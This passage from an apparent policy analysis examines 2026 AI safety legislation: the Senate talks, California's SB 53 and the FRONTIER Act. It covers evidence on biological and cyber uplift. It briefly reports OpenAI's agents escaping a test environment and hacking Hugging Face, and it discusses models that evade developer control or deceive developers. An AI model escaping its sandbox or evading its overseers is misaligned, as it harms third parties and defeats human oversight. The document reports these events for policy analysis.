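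Although the bill covers only a short list of hazards, it also imposes duties on companies that make no AI models. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have to establish who their foreign customers are, who ultimately owns them and where they will use the product. Operators of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have to report their facilities.

### Two hazards, then a duty of care

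In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were working on a new bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cruz said the bill aimed "to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, described the same target and added that developers would have to work with government experts to test their models.

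Taken literally, Cruz's list covers two hazards, fewer than Romney's. It omits cyberattacks, so a regulator limited to it could not have acted on the incident in which OpenAI's software agents hacked another company. OpenAI's disclosure of that incident in July did much to create the demand for a law.

The senators had not published a draft, so the details come from aides and lobbyists. Within days, the reported proposals went well beyond two weapons. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". They also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge its decisions in federal court. Three days later, Reuters'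 *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

A duty of care makes this a different kind of law from a list of hazards officials may act on, because it requires companies to take enough care and leaves somebody to decide later, case by case, how much is enough. If the bill tied that duty to nuclear and biological weapons, the mandate would still be narrow, though the test within it would be vague. If it tied the duty to "catastrophic risks" without a closed definition, the commerce secretary would decide both which risks counted and how much care was enough. Cruz's phrase and the aides' phrase could describe the same draft or very different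 ones.

The measure's preemption clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, and one aide's examples were again nuclear and biological weapons. States would have kept their power over all other risks. But if the clause covered even slightly more than the federal mandate, some risks would have had no regulator, because Congress would have removed the states' power over them without giving it to anyone else.

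People objected to the bill for different reasons. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it well-intentioned but said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it concerned reporting after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident," he said. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had made her concerns public by September 11, when *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go. Newsquawk, a market news service, summarised a Punchbowl report that Anthropic had also held up an agreement. The company reportedly wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. That account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources.

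None of these critics questioned whether the government should try to stop AI-assisted weapons. They disagreed about which other harms to include, whether officials should act before or after an incident, and how much power Commerce should have. So the talks are fairly good evidence that a weapons list meets Test 2, and that agreeing to target weapons settles only a small part of a bill.

### The stall, and the position in December 2026

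By late September the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the committee would not take up a bill before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill.

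Cantwell published her own framework on October 7. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department, would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. She also listed the harms, which included loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments, as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check them before release. Separately, she called for human oversight of AI decisions about jobs, health care and credit, with a way for people to challenge them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes the combined target as "catastrophic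 risks and other AI harms".

Cruz and Cantwell therefore disagree partly about which catastrophes belong on the list and partly about whether one law should cover everything. A legislature could accept Cantwell's longer list and still leave credit decisions to another statute.

The election shifted the odds towards Cantwell. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicted that Cantwell would chair the Commerce Committee from January and described Congress as far less likely than before to preempt state AI laws. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV as *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, a spokeswoman for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised "comprehensive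 legislation" on risks to national security, workers and consumers. Cruz told the same reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

A weapons bill could still return. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Catastrophic risk is the part of AI policy on which Cruz has offered to cooperate. Democrats who start with a comprehensive bill may be able to pass only its weapons provisions.

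### Biology: what a trial with nine successes can show

The best direct evidence on biological uplift is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, the kind of work behind the horsepox experiment.

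The main measure was whether a participant completed the core of that workflow. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The models may still have helped, because with so few successes, chance could easily hide a real difference. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval for the AI group's advantage of about −9 to +6 percentage points. The upper end would nearly double the novices' success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group.

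Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The result does rule out the most alarming claim about that generation of models, that they could turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, which could matter if many people tried.

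The trial also measured only one part of the danger. A terrorist would need to obtain materials, produce enough of an agent and release it, and any of these steps could fail. But the trial could understate the danger because its participants were novices. A trained biologist who lacks one particular skill might gain much more from a model than somebody who has never kept cells alive.

A null result for mid-2025 models also doesn't show that later models are safe. If a trial shows that a model helps novices make a virus, a more capable successor with the same safeguards will almost certainly help at least as much. But if a trial finds no help, the successor may have gained the missing ability, and people also get better at using the tools. Laboratory trials take months to prepare, run and analyse, while the 2024 bill allowed 90 days for a review. A regulator would therefore have to judge each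 new model by quicker substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems or interviews in which biologists probe what the model knows. Hong and colleagues found that strong models' results on written biology tests had not led to success in the laboratory. The substitutes may therefore exaggerate the danger, though nobody knows how long that gap will last.

### Safeguards without proof

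Developers have responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards before they had proof of danger. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" biological capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could do this, but switched on the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier because it could no longer rule out the danger.

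Anthropic has since divided the hazard into two levels. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Two competent reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about this conclusion, because it depends mostly on how they interpret words like "significantly".

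The precaution makes sense for a company, because unnecessary safeguards inconvenience some biologists and use some computing power, while missing safeguards could lead to many deaths. The same reasoning is harder to write into a law. If an official may block any model that nobody can prove safe, the official can block almost any advanced model, and the hazard list does very little to limit that power. If the official must first prove that a model gives substantial uplift, the model may have been on sale for a year before the proof is ready. The 2024 bill lets the under secretary decide, who "determines" whether risks are insufficiently mitigated. Legislators could instead state how much evidence each power requires, such as reasonable suspicion to demand more testing and much stronger evidence to prohibit a release. Tucker's demand for a clear goal applies to this standard of evidence as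 much as to naming the hazard.

### Cyber: better measurements, of an incomplete thing

Models' hacking skills are easier to measure than their biology skills because the test takes place on computers. Researchers can build an imitation network, have a model attack it and record how far it gets. They can repeat the test with the next model the same week.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built such a range. One exercise imitates a company's network and divides an attack into 32 steps, from first looking around to taking control of the network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

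The institute also measures time horizons. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate. Officials can follow this single figure over time, and it has been doubling in a matter of months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute found that the newest models had risen above its earlier trend. This measure is much more useful to a regulator than the biology trial because it shows a clear direction and others can repeat the test.

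But the imitation network had no active defenders. In a real company, an unusual login may set off an alarm, and a security team may cut off the intruder or lock down the machines it is trying to reach. A model on the range faced no penalty for activity that could give it away. The result therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network once it has a foothold. This is serious because many real networks are weakly protected, but it does not establish that the model could break into a well-run bank.

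Other omissions make tests understate the danger. A tester stops after a fixed number of attempts and amount of computing, while a determined attacker can keep trying and buy more computing. An attacker can also run many copies at once or add a skilled human where the model gets stuck. No test range can include every real system, with its forgotten servers and careless staff. The strongest evidence about real targets came by accident, when OpenAI's agents left a test in July 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face.

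OpenAI's own scale is meant to cover attacks on real targets. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model is at the "Critical" cyber level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general instruction. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February 2026. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model.

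Two days later OpenAI began to release Astra. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and a small group of testers gets the full abilities. This arrangement may well be reasonable, but the capability finding does little to settle whether it is. Everyone could agree that Astra had reached the highest level on the scale and still disagree about whether refusals are enough protection when clever users will spend months trying to defeat them. Under the 2024 bill, the whole dispute would have been about whether the risk was "sufficiently mitigated", which cannot be determined by testing the model on a hacking range. An official would need to test the safeguards separately, and repeat those tests after release as people found ways round them.

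Defenders also matter because a model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner as much as a thief, provided the owner looks first and can repair the flaws. Delaying the model's release keeps it from both. Biological weapons tests have no real equivalent, because although hospitals benefit from models that understand viruses, building a virus does not help defend a hospital. A cyber regulator therefore has to weigh how quickly a model would help attackers against how quickly it would help everyone else patch their software, but existing tests measure only the help to attackers.

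### The objection that nobody has agreed how to measure

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its own blueprint for a national AI law. It proposed that a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate the most capable models before release. The blueprint covered weapons and cyberattacks, but also loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through it provision by provision.

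In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which takes its title from the blueprint, Khan (2026) accepted that a narrow mandate is easier to administer because officials have fewer kinds of risk to evaluate. But she objected that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measure, and that there is no agreed way to evaluate a model even for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would be measuring.

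Khan expected two problems. First, the law would depend on undefined terms. OpenAI attached duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and Khan pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which officials had still not settled after four years which incidents companies must report. Second, if Congress preempts state laws first, they will stop applying before the federal rules work. Congress can preempt state laws in a sentence, but building the tests and finding the people to run them takes years. Her warning applies directly to the Senate talks, where preemption was part of the bargain.

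Khan also noted that much would depend on staffing. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so delays at a busy agency would not hold up releases. The 2024 bill gave officials the power to prohibit, but any regulator with a 90-day deadline and too few testers will be tempted either to approve models without enough testing or to block them on weak evidence.

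The best reply starts with the fact that a weapons-only mandate excludes two of the hazards Khan found hardest to measure. For the rest, Test 4 requires only workable tools that outsiders can judge, not universal agreement on one method. The British range meets much of that standard for hacking. Doctors can work with imperfect tests because they know roughly how often each one is wrong and order a second when it matters.

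A defender can add that the methods will never mature if everyone waits for them, because no agency will hire the biologists and build the test networks until a law gives it the job and the access. The chemical security program also built its inspectorate only after it had legal authority. The 2024 bill would have given the office one year to design its evaluation. Khan's account suggests that this was much too short, but a legislature could set a longer period.

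The reply justifies giving officials access to models, staff to test them and authority to make companies report their own findings. Khan herself thought Congress could set up published safety reports most quickly, because companies already write them and could be required to file an unredacted version with a regulator. The reply is a weaker argument for letting officials block a model in the first year using a test nobody has checked, and weaker still for preempting state laws at the same time. Congress could grant these powers in stages, and let officials block models only after outside scientists had tried to find fault with the test.

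CAISI's dependence on companies is harder to reduce. Khan argued that the government could obtain the access, methods and talent to run the evaluations itself, and that with roughly five frontier developers this might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. Until the government runs its own evaluations, companies will help write the tests they have to pass. A short hazard list at least limits how many tests outsiders have to check for company influence.

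### Which tests a weapons list passes

A weapons list passes Test 2 more easily than any other AI mandate. Cruz and Cantwell disagree about much else, but both want the government to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons. The agreement is weaker for cyber capabilities, where delaying a model also denies defenders a tool. It also does not extend to how much delay or secrecy the public should accept.

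The list of hazards only partly satisfies Test 1. Judges could stop an official who tried to regulate copyright, but Congress would still have to set the baseline for uplift, the evidence needed for each power and the meaning of adequate safeguards. The 2024 bill left all three largely to an under secretary. Overseers could count reviews and read rubrics, but they could not easily tell whether good outcomes came from careful regulation or luck.

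The list does not help satisfy Test 3. The events of 2026 clearly show the pressures on politicians, as alarm led to a flurry of proposals in early September but no committee vote by the end of the month. An office inside the Commerce Department would face the same pressures, so neither Senate proposal solves the problem that could justify an insulated agency.

The hazards differ on Test 4. Cyber does best because its tests are repeatable and outsiders can criticise them, though nobody can yet say how the results transfer to defended targets. Biology has one small trial of models that are now old, plus some quicker proxy tests. For nuclear weapons, most of the people who know which answers would help a bomb-maker hold security clearances. Their tests may be excellent, but independent scientists cannot check them, and Congress would have to rely on cleared staff and closed hearings. The public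 agrees most about the two hazards on Cruz's short list, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

A weapons list also does fairly well on Test 5. The remaining danger is the power to stop a release. An official who delays a company's main product for 90 days, and perhaps another 90, gives its rivals an advantage worth a great deal of money. When an elected administration holds this power, voters at least know whom to blame for the delay. If Congress gave the same power to officials with secure terms, the biological and nuclear parts of the list would fail Test 4 on the measurements available in 2026, and the cyber part would be borderline.

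## California's SB 53: catastrophe defined by a single incident

The Senate proposals combine a short list of hazards with strong powers, such as keeping a model off the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a broader scope but weaker powers. It covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but it mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious accidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Federal bills have since used its definition of "catastrophic risk".

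### What counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk in one long sentence, and a risk has to satisfy every part of it to qualify.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated and dangers too remote to take seriously. The act doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material, so a developer that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten thousand deaths has to judge for itself whether that risk qualifies. The definition concerns what could happen, so it can apply before anyone has been hurt.

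The developer's work with the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the main cause, but trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's notes, would presumably not count. Developing, storing, releasing or internally using the model all qualify, so the definition covers a model that only the company's own staff use, unlike the power to prohibit in the 2024 Senate bill.

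The harm threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, so stolen money counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase the act does not define. In that incident a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

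- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act therefore treats weapons and cyberattacks differently, although the Senate debate on both was mainly about uplift, the help a model gives a person. Such help is enough for weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful supervision. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

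The act excludes risks from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The exclusion for public information serves partly the same purpose as the baseline in the 2024 Senate bill, but it does not widen as older models improve, because it does not count information available from other foundation models. A developer can excuse dangerous advice by showing that a textbook gives the same advice, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot does.

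### A poisoning, a thousand frauds and a loss of jobs

Suppose a man with some chemistry training uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a theatre, injuring 60 people. If only 48 of the injuries are serious, the harm falls below the threshold. If all 60 are serious, the harm meets the threshold, comes from a single incident, and falls under the weapons clause. The remaining question would be what help the model gave. The exclusion would cover a published recipe that the model repeated, but probably not an explanation of why his first three batches failed, because that advice was specific to his mistakes and he could not have looked it up.

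Suppose that criminals around the world use frontier models to commit 1,000 unrelated frauds of $2 million each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each fraud is a separate incident and reaches only 0.2% of it. The frauds therefore fall outside the definition of catastrophe, even if the models ran every one without supervision, which would satisfy the clause on theft. If one unsupervised system instead took $2 million from each of 1,000 victims in a coordinated operation, a lawyer could argue that this was a single $2 billion incident, and a court would have to decide.

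Finally, suppose employers across the state replace 200,000 workers with AI over five years, and each worker loses $60,000 a year in pay. By the end, the lost pay comes to $12 billion a year. No single incident caused the loss, so it is not a catastrophic risk under the law. The list of conduct also excludes it, because lawfully replacing a worker involves no weapon, crime or loss of control of the model. Lost wages may not count as "property" either. Deleting the words "single incident" might bring the frauds within the law, but the lost jobs would still be outside it.

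The single-incident clause would keep most structural harm out of the act even if legislators later added to the list of conduct. The legislature seems to have intended this, since the act's findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, arising from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and call for "targeted interventions". California has dealt with several other AI problems in separate laws, including deepfakes, children's safety online and automated decisions, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* recounts.

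### What companies must do, and what officials may do

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company.

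Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Large developers send the governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act exempts these reports from public records requests.

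The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. This protection is slightly broader than the rest of the act because it covers dangers from any foundation model their company develops, including one below the computing threshold.

None of these provisions lets an official approve or block a model, or order a company to change its safety measures. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews the ones about incidents. Its main rule-making power is to accept a federal reporting scheme in place of California's, if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under it.

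SB 53 leaves much of the discretion to the companies. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and chooses the safeguards that apply once they are met. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but has no standard for judging whether the framework is good enough, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

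### Who may change the definitions, and the bill Newsom vetoed

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It is to prefer definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Its recommendations go to the legislature and have no effect unless legislators pass a new law. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among the three, so its 50-person and $1 billion figures have no scheduled review. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may become dangerous, and said that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

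Elected legislators keep control of the definitions, as under the 2024 Senate bill, but updates are slower. The delay will probably matter more for the computing threshold than for the harm threshold, because training methods change quickly, while the death of 50 people will remain just as serious.

SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, would have given appointed officials more say. From 2027, a state agency could have revised the computing threshold by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, changing which models the law covered without a vote of the legislature. The harm threshold would have stayed in the statute.

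The bill was also much more demanding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it created new liability for harms caused by AI, required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, and made cloud computing firms check who their customers were. It required outside audits too, but Wiener dropped that requirement from SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

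Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings or for critical decisions, according to a TechCrunch report that Liberal.gr carried in Greek.

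Both objections concern which models the law covers, and both apply almost equally to SB 53. It still selects models by the computing used to train them, and it doesn't distinguish between a model that runs a hospital and one that writes advertisements. The large change was in what the state could require of developers. A California legislative staff analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. One possible explanation for the veto and the later signature is that crude coverage matters less when developers only have to publish a document. Another is lobbying. Broadband Breakfast attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53.

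### The first year

The first public dispute over the law came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for failing to follow its published framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". The group could not take its accusation to court, because only the attorney general can seek the fine.

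ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this kind of difficulty. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argued that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to inspect developers. With expert staff and access to models, the state could verify more than it can from a company's own documents, which are unlikely to reveal what the company left out.

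Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, which is a serious weakness in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The attorney general will begin publishing a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports the same year.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law's definition also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI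 law it once fought*.

The state did act against OpenAI, but under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company. He sued on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

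Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum fine. But he also wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. If the suit succeeds, the state will have gained more control over a frontier developer through general consumer and nuisance law than through SB 53, which was written for such developers.

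This complicates the claim that a narrow mandate confines officials. SB 53 displaces city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk, but it leaves every other state law in force and adds its own duties to them. A word like "unfair" in one of those other laws gives an attorney general far more room than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. That latitude is less troubling in California than it would be with an insulated agency, because voters elect the attorney general and he has to persuade a judge before a company must change anything.

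The legislature has also supplemented SB 53. Wiener predicted in February that audit requirements might return under the next governor, but Newsom himself signed two audit bills in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. These bills could eventually supply some of the checking that SB 53 lacks, though a framework for audits is weaker than a requirement to undergo them.

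### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three states' laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

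New York's choice of a permanent office matters for delegation because such an office, like Ofcom, may gain new powers. California has instead divided the work among an emergency agency, a technology department and the attorney general, none of which exists mainly to oversee AI developers.

### Why the definition can afford to be vague

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53, arguing that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), is more cautious. It argues that officials who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law should first produce evidence. It also concludes that California needs better evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

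That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it is weaker evidence that narrowing a mandate makes delegation legitimate, because California delegated so little. SB 53 does well on Test 5 because its officials can hardly redistribute anything, and Test 4 is undemanding for a law whose main tool is a published report. The law offers nothing on Test 3, since no insulated agency holds legislators to a promise. On Test 1, an overseer can check whether a company published its framework on time, but not whether the framework made anyone safer.

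The definition is clearer than most, and much of that clarity comes from its numbers. The terms "foreseeable", "material", "expert-level" and "incident" are still open to interpretation. Under SB 53, their interpretation mostly affects what a company must write down, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. If Congress attached the same words to a power to block a model, whoever interpreted them could decide whether a company could sell its main product.

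## The FRONTIER Act: a narrow harm with wide discretion

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed almost exactly that in H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the harm threshold and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. It widens the weapons clause to cover cyber weapons and any help that is not publicly available, whereas California requires "expert-level" help. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

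The harm the Act covers is narrow by the standards of AI legislation. But officials and the private firms they license would still decide a great deal, above all how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept in return for a useful model.

### Three tiers of company

The bill sorts developers by computing power, revenue and spending, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

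| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department |
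| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

The spending criterion resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a company must also meet the revenue criterion. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

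A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, may raise any of these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. This seems a good limit on delegation, because the regulator can narrow its own reach but needs Congress to widen it, but it fits badly with the criteria for setting thresholds. The under secretary must set each threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. At the review held every two years, the under secretary could conclude that a threshold should be lowered but would have no power to lower it.

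### The under secretary and the private verifiers

The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to make three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish;
- procedures for licensing and overseeing the private verifiers;
- criteria for when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to require a new disclosure.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", and its subject is narrow. But the minimum requirements must address the risk thresholds that companies use to decide whether a model is dangerous. The under secretary could arguably set a minimum standard for those thresholds, and so write much of the policy that SB 53 leaves to developers.

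The under secretary would also have only six months to publish proposals, take public comments and answer them. The health department took about a year to do this for its pathogen list, even though it already had a staff and a list.

The verifiers are the bill's main addition to California's model. The annual auditor would check whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. To get a verifier's licence, a firm would submit its tests, its methods and its plan for correcting failures, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would then have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the under secretary and the developer at least every six months. If new information made an earlier finding wrong, it would have to send a further report within seven days.

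The developer chooses and hires its verifier, so a lenient firm may attract more customers. To discourage leniency, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But victims of a catastrophe could recover damages from a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

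No clause expressly orders a developer to carry out a verifier's recommendations. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and the under secretary might use that phrase to make some recommendations binding. Otherwise, the pressure to act on a bad report would come from publicity and the threat of suspension.

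### How much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Verifiers would assess whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

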